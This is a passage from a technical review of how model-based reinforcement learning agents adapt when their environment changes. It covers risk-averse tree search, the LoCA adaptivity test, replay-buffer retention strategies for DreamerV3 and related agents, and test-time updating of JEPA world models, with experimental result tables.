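A non-stationary Markov decision process is a version of the standard model in which transition probabilities and rewards can depend on time. If these could change arbitrarily at any moment, past experience would be useless, so researchers limit the change. Lecarpentier and Rachelson, who proposed this formulation in 2019, limited how fast the environment can change. Their agent knows the current dynamics exactly but doesn't know how they will change. At each step, their planner, risk-averse tree search (RATS), assumes that the agent will choose the best action and that the environment will then change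 in the most harmful way the limit allows.

Pettet and colleagues instead limit the total change since training, η, so the change can be sudden. Luo and colleagues also consider sudden changes, and argue that in practice an agent rarely knows even the current dynamics.

| | Alarm test and PDDP | PA-MCTS | ADA-MCTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| New dynamics | Given | Given | Learned while acting |
| What the agent keeps from before | Values and policy | Action values | Model of the dynamics |
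| What sets the level of trust | Drops in value along a path | One α for all states | Uncertainty about each state and action |

Luo and colleagues' planner, Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search (ADA-MCTS), predicts transitions with a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its weights instead of fixed ones. Drawing several sets of weights gives several predictions. If they differ widely for a state and action, the agent has epistemic uncertainty there, meaning it has too little data. Each prediction also includes an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, which is how random the outcome is. More data reduces only the epistemic uncertainty.

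The new network starts with the old one's weights and takes extra inputs that describe the current environment, so it can keep what both environments have in common and learn the differences separately. In the experiments, training began once the agent had collected 50 transitions.

At every simulated step, the search compares the old and new models on two kinds of uncertainty. If neither kind has risen by more than a threshold, the search samples the next state from the new model. Otherwise it uses the old model and assumes the worst outcome possible under that model.

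Suppose a path along a cliff is worth 0.8 if the agent doesn't fall and −1 if it does, which happens one time in ten. A safer path inland is worth 0.6. The cliff path is worth 0.62 on average, so an ordinary planner takes it. A cautious planner values the cliff path at its worst outcome, −1, and goes inland until it knows the cliff path well enough.

Luo and colleagues set the threshold for randomness to zero, so the agent can become less cautious only if the new environment seems no more random than the old one. If the ground has become more slippery, the agent should remain cautious however much it learns.

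The caution also has a gap, because the worst outcome comes from the old model and so can't be anything to which that model assigns zero probability. In a city where every street used to lead where the map said, the old model predicts only that driving onto the bridge leads to the other side. That is then also the worst case, so the cautious car still drives to the barrier. For seemingly stable environments, Luo and colleagues suggest adding noise to the model's probabilities when a sudden change occurs, which would let the search include other outcomes.

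ADA-MCTS was tested on three grid tasks: Frozen Lake, Cliff Walking and a narrow bridge between holes. In training, the agent moved as intended 70 per cent of the time. The table shows average discounted rewards for three of the new settings. The last column gives the rewards for a planner that had the true new dynamics.

| Task | Intended moves | MCTS, old model | RATS, old model | ADA-MCTS | MCTS, true new model |
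|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff Walking | 40% | −0.52 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Cliff Walking | 90% | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| Cliff Walking | 100% | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| Frozen Lake | 40% | −0.89 | 0.23 | 0.43 | −0.88 |
| Frozen Lake | 90% | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| Frozen Lake | 100% | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| Bridge | 40% | −0.71 | −0.68 | −0.64 | −0.70 |
| Bridge | 90% | 0.14 | −0.04 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
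| Bridge | 100% | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.73 |

Caution helped most where a safe route existed and the ground was slippery. It made little difference on the bridge, where every route is dangerous. When moves became fully reliable, plain MCTS with the old model beat ADA-MCTS on all three tasks. ADA-MCTS was guarding against slips that no longer happened, while plain MCTS still found the best route with its outdated model.

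ADA-MCTS also beat RATS in 16 of 18 settings when RATS had the true new dynamics, although some of the differences were smaller than the margins of error. RATS searched only three steps ahead, because deeper searches took hours per decision. At that depth, RATS took 20 to 25 seconds per decision, compared with four to seven for ADA-MCTS.

The last column may overstate how well ADA-MCTS handles change. On the slipperiest Frozen Lake, plain MCTS scored −0.88 and ADA-MCTS scored 0.43, even though plain MCTS had the true dynamics and 30,000 simulations per decision. No planner can beat the best use of a correct model on average, so the plain search must have been far from its optimum. Part of the advantage of ADA-MCTS may therefore come from making up for a weak search rather than from handling change well.

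A further test separated the effect of caution from that of learning. On slippery ground, a cautious search that kept the old model and learned nothing did much better than plain MCTS. ADA-MCTS outperformed this cautious search only as moves became more reliable. This fits the threshold of zero, which lets the agent use what it has learned only when the environment is no more random than before.

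### Avoiding transitions that the model got wrong

An agent can also keep an outdated model and avoid the places where the model has failed. Tamassia describes two robot planners by Vemula and colleagues that work this way. CMAX, from 2020, leaves the model as it is and steers the planner away from regions where real outcomes did not match the predictions. A car with an old map would drive to the closed bridge once, record that the crossing failed, and plan around it from then on, without needing a new map or a retrained network.

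This works only if there is another way to the goal. Suppose a robot's only route leads through a door that has become stiff and opens more slowly than the model predicts. The robot still has to use that door. CMAX++, from 2021, adds values learned from real experience, so the planner can judge such a transition by what has happened there. Tamassia reports that it improved on the baselines in several simulated robot tasks. Neither planner would find a new tunnel, for the same reason that plain Dyna-Q missed the shortcut in Sutton's maze.

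## Relearning after a change, and the drag of old data

An agent that keeps learning can use new experience to correct its model's errors instead of working around them. But many such agents keep acting on old knowledge long after they have encountered the change.

Some of the delay occurs because the agent first has to observe the change. In *Physical Experience Builds Continual Spatial World Models* (2026), a gate closed on an agent's usual route through a maze. An agent that updated its model recovered once it could see the closed gate, and it changed course sooner when it could see farther. To measure the rest of the delay, researchers need a test in which the agent has already seen the change many times and only has to work out its consequences elsewhere.

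### The Local Change Adaptation test

Van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020) introduced such a test, called Local Change Adaptation (LoCA), in *The LoCA Regret*. They based it on neuroscience experiments that separate planning from habit in people and animals. For example, a rat learns to press a lever for food and later, away from the lever, learns to dislike that food. If it presses less as soon as it returns, it must have combined what it knew about the lever with what it learned about the food. A rat acting from habit would keep pressing until it had pressed the lever and received the food it now dislikes.

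A LoCA environment has two end points, T1 and T2, far apart. The agent can enter a small zone around T1 but cannot leave it. The experiment has three phases.

1. The agent trains in the whole environment, where reaching T1 earns 4 and reaching T2 earns 2.
2. The reward at T1 drops to 1. The agent now starts every episode inside the zone around T1, so it experiences nothing else.
3. The agent trains in the whole environment again. At regular intervals, the researchers pause its learning, start it roughly midway between the end points, and check whether it goes to T2.

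One test environment was a 25-by-4 grid with a discount factor of 0.97. With this discount, a reward of 4 is worth about as much as a reward of 2 that is 23 steps closer. The agent should therefore head for T1 from almost every cell before the change and for T2 from almost every cell outside the zone afterwards, even though only one reward has changed.

An ideal model-based agent replaces the 4 in its model with a 1, recalculates its plans and goes to T2 in the first test of phase 3. Van Seijen and colleagues measure how far an agent falls short of this with the LoCA regret:

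regret = Σ (1 − fᵢ) · Δ

Here fᵢ is the fraction of episodes in the i-th test that end at T2 in time, and Δ is the number of training steps between tests. An agent that failed every test episode for 2,000 training steps and then passed every later one would have a regret of 2,000.

Van Seijen and colleagues first tested agents that store what they learn in tables.

| Agent in the grid | LoCA regret |
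|---|---|
| Learned model, full recalculation of values at every step | 0 |
| The same model, one value update per step | 1,720 |
| Sarsa(λ), which has no model | 14,920 |
| Q-learning, which has no model | 39,520 |

The first agent still had zero regret when it learned its model ten times more slowly, because it had time to get the model right before phase 3. The second agent had the same information but planned much less with it, so in this case more planning did remove the error.

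### MuZero's result

Van Seijen and colleagues then tested MuZero on a version of Mountain Car, in which a weak cart has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. T1 was at the top of the hill and T2 was at the bottom, where the cart had to be nearly at rest. MuZero's best setting had a regret of 2,240, compared with 7,300 for Sarsa(λ). Other settings that learned the task had regrets as high as 6,120. MuZero adapted faster than an agent without a model, but fell well short of the ideal on a simple task.

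Doubling the search from 50 to 100 simulations per move made no substantial difference. Each end point was about 80 to 120 steps from the test positions, so most simulations would have ended far from both and relied on MuZero's value network.

Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, explain why that network stayed out of date. After each search, MuZero stores the resulting value estimate in its replay buffer, the store of past experience it trains on, and later uses the estimate as a training target. In phase 2, MuZero runs new searches only near T1, so the targets for all other places still date from when the reward at T1 was 4. MuZero keeps training its value network on these old targets, which preserves the error.

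### Why PlaNet and DreamerV2 failed

Wan and colleagues simplified the test. They measured the agent's average reward in every phase and called the agent adaptive if it came close to the best possible result in phase 2 while still training only near T1.

Wan and colleagues applied this version to PlaNet and DreamerV2, using a simulated arm with two joints and two targets. The agents saw the arm only through camera images. The researchers also increased PlaNet's planning budget to a horizon of 50 steps and 25 rounds of 4,000 sequences. That comes to 5 million predicted steps per decision, about 40 times as many as in the original PlaNet.

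Both agents learned the first task but failed to adapt in phase 2. When they kept their old data, they also did poorly in phase 3, when they could explore everywhere again. No setting that Wan and colleagues tried reached 80 per cent of the best possible reward in that phase, and DreamerV2 kept going to the worse target even after much longer training.

From these experiments and some with small tables, Wan and colleagues identified four causes of failure:

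- **Values updated only where the agent goes.** News of a lower reward at T1 never reaches the values of distant states. MuZero's stored targets have a similar effect.
- **A model that assumes the old policy.** A model may predict where the agent will be in several steps from its first action alone. It then implicitly assumes that the remaining actions will follow the old habits. In the grid, van Seijen and colleagues found that the regret rose from 1,680 with a one-step model to 34,770 with a five-step model.
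- **Interference from old data.** A large buffer still contains many samples in which T1 pays 4, and these pull the model's predictions back towards the old reward.
- **Catastrophic forgetting.** If the buffer contains only recent samples, the neural network loses what it knew about places the agent no longer visits.

Old data slows relearning because a model that fits all the samples from T1 equally well predicts their average reward. The reward at T1 was 4 before the change and 1 after it, so if a share p of the samples are old, the model predicts 4p + (1 − p). This stays above the 2 available at T2 until p falls below one third. An agent with 100,000 old samples from T1 would therefore need more than 200,000 new ones before its model ranked the two targets correctly.

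Emptying the buffer doesn't help either. Wan and colleagues emptied it at the start of phase 2 and refilled it with 50 random episodes. DreamerV2 then learned the new reward at T1 correctly, but its predictions everywhere else became completely wrong.

Wan and colleagues did find that a modified version of Dyna with a linear model adapted well. Each of the model's inputs covers only a small patch of the environment, so learning about one patch hardly affects the rest. The agent also stores many of the states it has visited and starts its simulated steps from them. These old states do no harm because the agent stores only where it has been and uses the current model to predict what would happen there now. When Wan and colleagues replaced the linear functions with neural networks, the dilemma returned, and no buffer size they tried solved it.

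### Deleting only what is nearby

When an ordinary replay buffer is full, it deletes its oldest samples, wherever they came from. Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, proposed LoFo, a method that instead deletes the oldest sample near the new one.

1. The agent first moves at random and trains a network f that turns each state into a list of numbers. Training reduces ‖f(s) − f(s′)‖² + (β − Σ‖f(s) − f(s̄)‖²)², where s′ is one action away from s, the states s̄ are random others, and β is a constant. States that are close together in the environment thus get similar numbers.
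2. The agent then keeps f fixed. For each new sample, it finds all stored samples whose starting state is within a set distance, as measured by f.
3. If there are already enough samples in that neighbourhood, it deletes the oldest of them.
4. It adds the new sample and trains its model on random samples from the whole buffer.

In phase 2, new samples from T1 replace the old T1 samples in the LoFo buffer, while samples from the rest of the environment stay. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues tested this buffer with a neural-network version of Dyna on Mountain Car and a small grid world. The agent came close to the best possible reward after the change, but did not adapt when it used ordinary buffers. In Mountain Car, the LoFo buffer ended with about 30,000 samples, compared with 4.5 million in the best ordinary buffer.

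Both sides of the dilemma appeared in a single run in the grid world. With the two largest ordinary buffers, the agent performed almost perfectly for a while in phase 2, when new samples from T1 outnumbered the old ones but the buffer still held samples from elsewhere. Its performance then declined as the buffer discarded the samples from elsewhere.

LoFo also made PlaNet and DreamerV2 adaptive in the arm task. DreamerV2 learns from sequences rather than single steps, so the agent keeps the sequences but blanks out the rewards that LoFo would have deleted. At the end of phase 2, DreamerV2 with LoFo correctly predicted a reward of about 1 at T1. With a large ordinary buffer it predicted about 2.5, and with a small one it predicted T1 correctly but had forgotten the reward at T2.

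These tests changed only the reward. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues warn that a change in the dynamics would alter the distances that f has learned. Before the bridge closed, its two ends were close together. A fixed f would still treat them as close, so new samples from in front of the barrier could delete correct samples from the far side.

### A separate model for each region

*Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup, 2024) divides the model as well as the data. During its first random exploration, the agent groups states by reward and assigns a separate model and buffer to each group. In all the tests it found three groups: T1, T2 and everything else.

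The agent also trains a classifier to recognise rewards that don't fit any known group. When it finds one, it identifies the group the state belongs to, empties that group's buffer and retrains only that group's model. It keeps updating its values using all the models, so the new reward at T1 can affect its plans everywhere.

This first version took three times as much memory and time as an ordinary agent. A second version uses less of both by sharing most of the network and the buffer, with a separate reward output and list of samples for each group. After a change, it retrains only the affected reward output. With the Dyna agent, both versions adapted much faster than LoFo, and the second version was also much faster with PlaNet and Dreamer.

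Alver and colleagues found similar results when rewards were random and when the zone around T1 also became slippery. But the slippery zone was a weak test of changed dynamics. The less compute-intensive version had frozen the part of its network that predicts movement, so it can't have learned about the slipping. It probably didn't need to, because the agent could not leave the zone and the best target from elsewhere was still T2.

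A closed bridge would be harder for this method to handle. If bumping into the barrier earns zero, like any other step, the agent gets no unusual reward to trigger clearing its old data.

### What DreamerV3 does after a change

MuZero, PlaNet and DreamerV2 are now old, but the LoCA results for their successors are incomplete. Alver and colleagues cite DreamerV3 (2023) among the agents they build on, but take their baselines from the DreamerV2 study. Other kinds of tests suggest that DreamerV3 still has trouble with change. In *Mars* (2024), DreamerV3 trained in the survival game Crafter earned an average reward of 11.5 in that game, 5.3 in a version with different terrain, and 1.2 when the survival rules and the dependencies between tasks changed too.

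More recent studies let DreamerV3 continue to learn. Yang (2026), in *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, gave it a way to detect a sudden change and delete most of its old data. The detector uses a prediction error that DreamerV3 already computes when it trains its model. It compares each new error with the average and standard deviation of 100 recent ones, which gives a standardised error z, and adds up the excess in a CUSUM (cumulative sum) test:

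S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + z_t − 0.5)

The alarm goes off when S exceeds 8. If the error jumps to three standard deviations above average, S rises by 2.5 per reading and passes 8 on the fourth. Yang took one reading every 100 frames, so detection would take about 400 frames. The baseline moves with recent errors, so the slow changes of normal learning don't set off the alarm. Gradual wear in a motor probably wouldn't set it off either, and Yang leaves gradual changes to future work.

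After an alarm, the agent leaves its neural networks as they are but cuts its replay buffer from about 150,000 samples to the most recent 10,000. New experience soon replaces the remaining old data.

Yang tested this on a simulated two-legged walker when gravity doubled or its motors lost half their strength. One baseline kept all its data. Another, which Yang calls respawning, also kept the data but replaced the part of the model that predicts movement with an untrained one. The table shows average scores over three runs.

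| Change | Frames after the change | All data kept | Respawning | Old data deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double gravity | First 30,000 | 268 | 171 | 323 |
| Double gravity | Next 60,000 | 256 | 441 | 459 |
| Half motor strength | First 30,000 | 172 | 183 | 278 |
| Half motor strength | Next 60,000 | 173 | 440 | 467 |

The agent that kept everything did not recover. Deleting the data and replacing the dynamics model led to similar final scores, but the agent with the new model scored worse at first because that model had to learn from scratch. Even the best scores were only about half of the roughly 900 the walker had reached before the change. It is unclear how much of the shortfall was avoidable, since walking may be harder with double gravity or weak motors.

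In these comparisons, the agents responded at the known time of the change. Yang let the detector trigger the response only for double gravity. It raised the alarm 200 to 1,000 frames after the change, with no earlier false alarms, and the agent recovered as well as it did when responding at the known time.

When gravity rose by only 50%, deleting the old data hurt performance. The agent that kept its data returned to about 900 on its own, while the one that deleted it levelled off at about 716.

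### When old data are worth keeping

Whether old data helps after a change depends on the size of the change. Suppose a robot estimates a quantity from 90 measurements made before a change and 10 made after it. The noise in each measurement has standard deviation σ, and the change shifted the true value by M. Averaging all 100 gives an expected squared error of (0.9M)² + σ²/100, while averaging only the 10 new ones gives σ²/10. The two are equal when M = σ/3. If the shift is smaller, the robot should keep the old measurements, because they reduce the error from noise by more than the error they add.

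This is a special case of a formula from Yang, Thompson and Konidaris (2026), in *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They tested DreamerV3 on the same walker with four rules for its replay data: keeping everything, keeping only the newest 10,000 samples, giving less weight to samples that its model predicted badly, and keeping a more varied selection of its whole history.

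| Change | Everything kept | Newest 10,000 only | Weighted by prediction error | Varied selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motors at half strength | 177 | 323 | 163 | 387 |
| One motor disabled | 232 | 404 | 246 | 418 |
| Half strength, on and off | 481 | 290 | 464 | 484 |
| No change | 936 | 735 | 936 | 816 |

Keeping only recent data helped after both permanent changes and hurt in the other two cases. When the motors kept returning to their original strength, the agent had discarded data that it soon needed again. With permanent changes of different sizes, deleting old data began to help when the motors lost somewhere between 40 and 50 per cent of their strength.

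Weighting samples by prediction error barely helped. A likely reason is that the model had learned from the old data and still predicted them well, so at first the new samples would have had the larger errors and been mistaken for the bad ones.

The varied selection did best after every change, though it reduced performance somewhat when nothing changed. *ARROW* (Alyahya, Al Siyabi and colleagues, 2026) develops a similar idea, dividing DreamerV3's memory equally between recent experience and a random sample of its whole history. On six Atari games learned one after another, it forgot much less than DreamerV3 with the same amount of memory. However, it was designed to preserve old skills, and the random sample would also preserve old rewards at T1.

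Yang and colleagues repeated some of these tests with the MPC agent TD-MPC2. After a motor failed, keeping only recent data raised its score by 8 points, less than the margin of error. TD-MPC2 scored nearly 800 with all its data, so it had less room to improve. The experiment doesn't show whether its planning or some other difference from DreamerV3 made it more robust. When the motor changes came and went, deleting old data lowered its score by 123 points.

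Detecting the change was easier than deciding which data to delete. A separate program estimated the motors' response from recorded actions and joint speeds, and located the permanent loss of strength within one episode in all five runs. It selected the better replay rule in only three. In the other two, it incorrectly estimated the size of the change or misidentified which data were out of date.

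### A good model with a policy that forgets

Keeping the right data may not be enough. Nijjer (2026), in *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, trained DreamerV3 on four small grid tasks in turn and never deleted any data. In all three runs, its score on the second task later fell below the pass mark of 0.6, to between 0.25 and 0.51. The policy had worsened, but its world model still distinguished success from failure on that task as well as it had just after learning it.

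Nijjer then froze the model and retrained only the policy, with no new real experience. DreamerV3's normal method, reinforcement learning on simulated experience, did not reliably restore the skill in any of the three runs. Nijjer also tried generating simulated sequences with the policy, scoring them with the model and training the policy to imitate the best quarter. This method recovered the skill in all three runs, after 2,000 to 7,500 updates.

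Nijjer studied agents returning to old tasks rather than facing a changed world, and only in small environments. Still, the result resembles Dyna-AHC's failure at the blocked path, where a separately stored policy also did not improve when the model did. An agent that searched the model before each action might have avoided the problem, but Nijjer did not test this.

### Robots that retrain themselves

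Domberg and Schildbach (2026), in *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, used DreamerV3 in simulation and on a real vehicle. While the robot acts, its model predicts observations and rewards 15 steps ahead. If the average error of either prediction moves more than three standard deviations from its usual level, the robot starts training again, using only data collected after the change. Training stops when the errors, the reward and several internal measures have settled.

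| Robot and change | Real steps to adapt |
|---|---|
| Simulated walker, one joint weakened | Under 10,000 for most measures |
| Simulated four-legged robot, one leg slowed to a third of its speed | About 5,000 to walk steadily, up to 17,000 until training stopped |
| Model car, moved from simulation to a real track | About 10,000 to drive steadily, about 40,000 to match its reward in simulation |
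| The same car, with socks over its rear wheels | About 10,000 |

At 20 steps per second, 10,000 steps took the car about eight minutes, and 40,000 would take just over half an hour. Domberg and Schildbach conclude that larger changes take proportionally longer to learn, although they base this on only a few cases. They did not test a version that kept its old data, so the results don't show how much deleting it helped.

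With socks on its wheels, the car slipped in corners and its reward fell by about 20 per cent, but its average prediction error hardly rose. The error in its predicted turning rate rose sharply, but averaging it with the errors in other measurements hid the increase. In an earlier study, *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (2025), Domberg and Schildbach changed one part of a simulated robot arm and found that predictions for some other parts stayed almost as accurate as before. A detector that averages all the prediction errors may therefore miss a local change unless the reward also drops.

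Relearning this way also means making mistakes in the real world. The car hit the walls before it adapted, and Domberg and Schildbach note that a robot usually has to repeat a mistake several times before it learns to avoid it. In one run, the four-legged robot's measures never settled, and the program eventually ended the attempt.

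## Updating the transition model while acting

Retraining took Domberg and Schildbach's robots thousands of real steps. Several methods from 2026 try to correct a planner's model much sooner, while the agent is still working on its task. They start with a pretrained model and add an update to every cycle of model predictive control, so the agent plans, executes the first part of the plan, updates the model on what happened, and plans again.

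### Planning with a joint-embedding model

Most of these methods use a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). Its encoder turns each camera image into a list of numbers called the latent state, and its predictor uses the current latent state and an action to estimate the latent state of the next image. The model doesn't have to reconstruct the image, so it can leave out details that don't help prediction.

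Training compares the predictor's output with the encoder's output for the real next image. With this comparison alone, the encoder could give every image the same numbers, which would make every prediction perfect but useless. A common safeguard, called stop-gradient, treats the encoding of the next image as a fixed target, so training can reduce the difference only by moving the prediction towards the target.

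The training data need no rewards. To set a task, a person supplies an image of the goal, and the planner looks for an action sequence with a low cost

J = Σ w_k · ‖ẑ_k − z_goal‖²

Here ẑ_k is the predicted latent state after k steps, z_goal is the encoding of the goal image, and the weights w_k set how much each step counts. The planner usually minimises J with the cross-entropy method (CEM). The agent has no value estimate or prior policy, so its model is the only part that can be stale.

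### One gradient step per plan

*AdaJEPA* introduced this loop for JEPA models in June 2026. After executing the first part of a plan, the agent stores the result, keeps the five most recent transitions and takes one gradient step on

L_pred = (1/n) Σ ‖ f(E(oᵢ), aᵢ) − sg(E(oᵢ₊₁)) ‖²

In this formula, oᵢ and oᵢ₊₁ are the images before and after action aᵢ, E is the encoder, f is the predictor, sg marks the fixed target, and n is the number of stored transitions. By default, the step changes only the last block of the predictor and the last stage of the encoder. At the end of each episode, the agent returns to the pretrained model and deletes the stored transitions.

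Suppose the robot with the worn wheel has a model that predicts it will move w times the commanded distance. The model has w = 1, but the true factor is now 0.8. With a command of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, each gradient step on the squared error removes a fifth of the error in w. The error falls from 0.2 to 0.066 after five plans and to 0.002 after twenty.

*AdaJEPA* tested the method on changes in block shape, image quality, colour, maze layout and dynamics. For the maze tests with CEM, the table shows the percentage of episodes in which the agent reached the goal.

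| Maze test | Frozen model | Last predictor block updated | First predictor block updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original dynamics | 84.0 | 83.3 | 84.0 |
| One-fifth of the mass | 82.0 | 86.7 | 82.7 |
| 20 times the damping | 76.0 | 78.7 | 82.0 |
| New layouts | 49.3 | 55.3 | 70.7 |

Updating the model after a change in dynamics improved results by at most six points. The frozen model already performed fairly well in this case, possibly because its input included the last three images, which show how the agent was moving. Results on new layouts had more room for improvement, and they depended heavily on which block was updated.

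In the block-pushing tests, updating while acting improved a model trained on four shapes from 51 to 81 per cent on those shapes and from 36 to 52 per cent on three new ones. The gain was larger on the familiar shapes, which suggests that the same update rule can correct both an outdated model and one that never learned its training environment well. An updated model trained on only 1,000 trajectories of one shape reached 61 per cent on that shape, while a frozen model trained on 64,000 trajectories of four shapes reached 54 per cent on those four.

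When the agents could replan up to 30 times, the frozen model's success often levelled off early, while the updated model's kept rising. The frozen model repeated the same errors at every replan, so extra replanning helped more when the agent also learned from each attempt.

Soni, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Sandwich-Residuals*, tested the released AdaJEPA models under stronger changes. With 50 times the damping, the frozen model succeeded in 46.4 per cent of episodes, and AdaJEPA in 52.0 or 59.2 per cent depending on the block it updated. When the agent's body was ten times as dense, the best method raised success only from 38.0 to 42.8 per cent. The model may not be responsible for all the remaining failures, since a much heavier agent may be unable to reach some goals in time. With a lighter body, every updated version scored below the frozen model's 90.0 per cent, but the differences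 were smaller than the variation between runs.

Soni and colleagues also offer a smaller update that leaves the pretrained model unchanged and trains only small corrections to the predictor's inputs and outputs. One correction adjusts the action according to the agent's current state, which suits a change in damping because the same push now has less effect. With 50 times the damping, this method's success rate was 66.0 per cent. Over 21 conditions, it achieved 95 per cent of the success rate of the better AdaJEPA version while adjusting about 99,500 parameters instead of 3.7 to 9.9 million.

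### Favouring models in which the goal looks reachable

AdaJEPA's loss covers only the actions that the agent has executed. As with the sorting robot that never tried its gripper, the model can fit all of those and still be wrong about the action that would solve the task. Mete and colleagues address this in OpTTA, which stands for optimistic test-time adaptation, by adding a second term to the loss:

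L = L_pred + α · L_plan

L_plan is the average cost J over the 200 action sequences from the last round of CEM. The update keeps these sequences fixed and changes the predictor so that it predicts they end closer to the goal, whereas a planner normally keeps the model fixed and changes the actions to lower J. The first term keeps the model's predictions consistent with what the agent has observed.

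The idea goes back to a 1982 method by Kumar and Becker for choosing between models that fit the data equally well. The sorting robot had two such models, so a small preference for the one with the higher achievable success would make it try the gripper. If that preference were wrong, three failed lifts in a row would favour the model with a 30 per cent success rate over the one with 90 per cent by 343 to 1. The robot could then go back to suction.

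The weight α balances the two terms. At each replan, Mete and colleagues set it so that the gradient of the second, optimistic term is √(k/30) times as large as that of the first, where k is the number of replans so far and 30 is the maximum. The optimistic term therefore has no influence at first and gains influence with each replan if the task remains unsolved.

The experiments compared OpTTA with a frozen model and with AdaJEPA's prediction-only update. Besides LeWorldModel, they used temporal straightening, which trains a JEPA to keep its latent paths fairly straight, and DINO-WM, which uses an existing image encoder. The table gives success rates after up to 30 replans when only the predictor was updated.

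| Model and task | Change | Frozen | AdaJEPA | OpTTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel, block pushing | Corrupted images | 58.5 | 62.4 | 68.5 |
| LeWorldModel, reaching | Corrupted images | 52.8 | 60.3 | 70.8 |
| LeWorldModel, TwoRoom | Corrupted images | 61.0 | 57.6 | 57.2 |
| Temporal straightening, block pushing | Corrupted images | 47.8 | 58.3 | 74.0 |
| DINO-WM, block pushing | Corrupted images | 45.3 | 57.1 | 58.8 |
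| Temporal straightening, block pushing | New colours | 38.1 | 40.8 | 55.2 |
| Temporal straightening, block pushing | New shapes | 34.7 | 55.2 | 58.3 |
| Temporal straightening, maze | Mass or damping | 85.6 | 87.6 | 89.2 |

On average, OpTTA gained 13.5 points over the frozen model and AdaJEPA gained 6.9. When the encoder also adapted, OpTTA's average gain was still 13.5 points and AdaJEPA's was 7.5. However, only the last row concerns altered dynamics, where OpTTA gained 3.6 points and AdaJEPA gained 2.0. OpTTA also improved temporal straightening by 23.2 points on block pushing when nothing had changed, nearly as much as with corrupted images. Much of the improvement must therefore come from correcting errors the model already had.

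Both methods did worse than the frozen model in TwoRoom, where the agent has to pass through a door between two rooms. AdaJEPA lowered success by 3.4 points and OpTTA by 3.8 with corrupted images, and both lowered it slightly with clean images. Mete and colleagues do not explain why. Optimism could favour a model in which the agent passes through the wall, but that would not explain why the prediction-only update also failed.

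OpTTA's advantage over AdaJEPA may also depend on which part of the predictor the agent updates. In a block-pushing test with darkened images, OpTTA reached 76.0 per cent and AdaJEPA 44.7 per cent when they updated the predictor's last block, as in the main comparison. When they updated the first block, the figures were 72.7 and 68.7 per cent. The gap shrank from 31 points to 4, but the test covered only one kind of corruption at one strength.

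Two other tests support the optimism explanation. Reversing the sign of the second term, which makes the model pessimistic about reaching the goal, lowered success in the same block-pushing test to 32.7 per cent, well below AdaJEPA's rate. On the reaching task, OpTTA's model also became more accurate than AdaJEPA's on a successful path the agent had not taken, though on block pushing the two were about equally accurate on such a path.

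### Keeping the updates from one episode to the next

AdaJEPA and OpTTA discard their updates after each episode. If the car's planner worked this way, it might learn to avoid the closed bridge during one drive and then head for it again on the next. JEPA-TTT (Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) instead keeps the updated predictor for the whole deployment, along with all the data collected since deployment began.

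The planner in JEPA-TTT looks for actions with high predicted task scores instead of using a goal image. A small network called a reward head learns before deployment to estimate the score from the latent state. The reward head and the encoder stay fixed while the predictor adapts, which keeps the objective and the meaning of the latent states constant. Adapting only the predictor would not help if a change affected the images or the rewards.

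Zhang and colleagues tested eight changes in how an agent's actions affect its environment. Each run lasted 500 episodes, and they evaluated the model on separate test episodes after every 50. The scores below range from 0 to 1. JEPA-TTT's score is the highest average reached at any evaluation after the start. The last column shows the score of a new model trained on 3,000 episodes of the changed environment.

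| Task and change | Fall in prediction error | Frozen model | JEPA-TTT | New model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block pushing, commands rotated by 90° | 89% | 0.08 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Block pushing, block moves at 90° to the push | 45% | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Two rooms, rotation varies from left to right | 89% | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Two rooms, rotation varies in both directions | 99% | 0.21 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
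| Two-joint arm, commands rotated by up to 155° | 77% | 0.37 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Two-joint arm, commands rotated by up to 165° | 82% | 0.37 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| Robot arm, commands on different axes interfere | 88% | 0.26 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Robot arm, axes swapped and commands delayed | 95% | 0.17 | 0.64 | 0.65 |

On average, the prediction error fell by 83 per cent and the score rose from 0.267 to 0.678. The score averaged 0.571 over the whole run, including the early episodes. A version of AdaJEPA that used the same reward head scored 0.297. A model-free policy that learned from the true rewards during the same 500 episodes scored 0.307.

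A larger fall in prediction error did not always mean that planning recovered better. When the block moved at right angles to the push, the error fell by only 45 per cent, but the score almost matched the new model's. The score for the two-joint arm stayed well below the new model's, even though the error fell much more.

A separate test isolated the effect of keeping updates between episodes. Two agents used only data from the current episode and made the same number of updates, but one returned to the pretrained predictor after each episode. The agent that kept its updates reached an average best score of 0.729, compared with 0.289 for the one that reset.

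Most of these episodes lasted 50 steps, enough for only ten plans. In the worn-wheel example, a learning rate of 0.01 would reduce the error from 0.2 to only 0.16 in ten updates. An agent that reset its model would start every episode at 0.2, while one that kept learning would reduce the error to about 0.001 after 250 updates. AdaJEPA uses a larger learning rate than JEPA-TTT, but ten updates may still be too few to learn a 90-degree rotation.

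Zhang and colleagues also varied how the agent used its data. Cutting each episode into training samples only at the points where the agent replanned gave an average best score of 0.497. Repeating those samples to allow more updates raised it to 0.625, and starting a new sample at every time step instead raised it to 0.671. Sampling at random from all the stored experience raised the best score only slightly, to 0.678, though the average over the run rose from 0.548 to 0.571.

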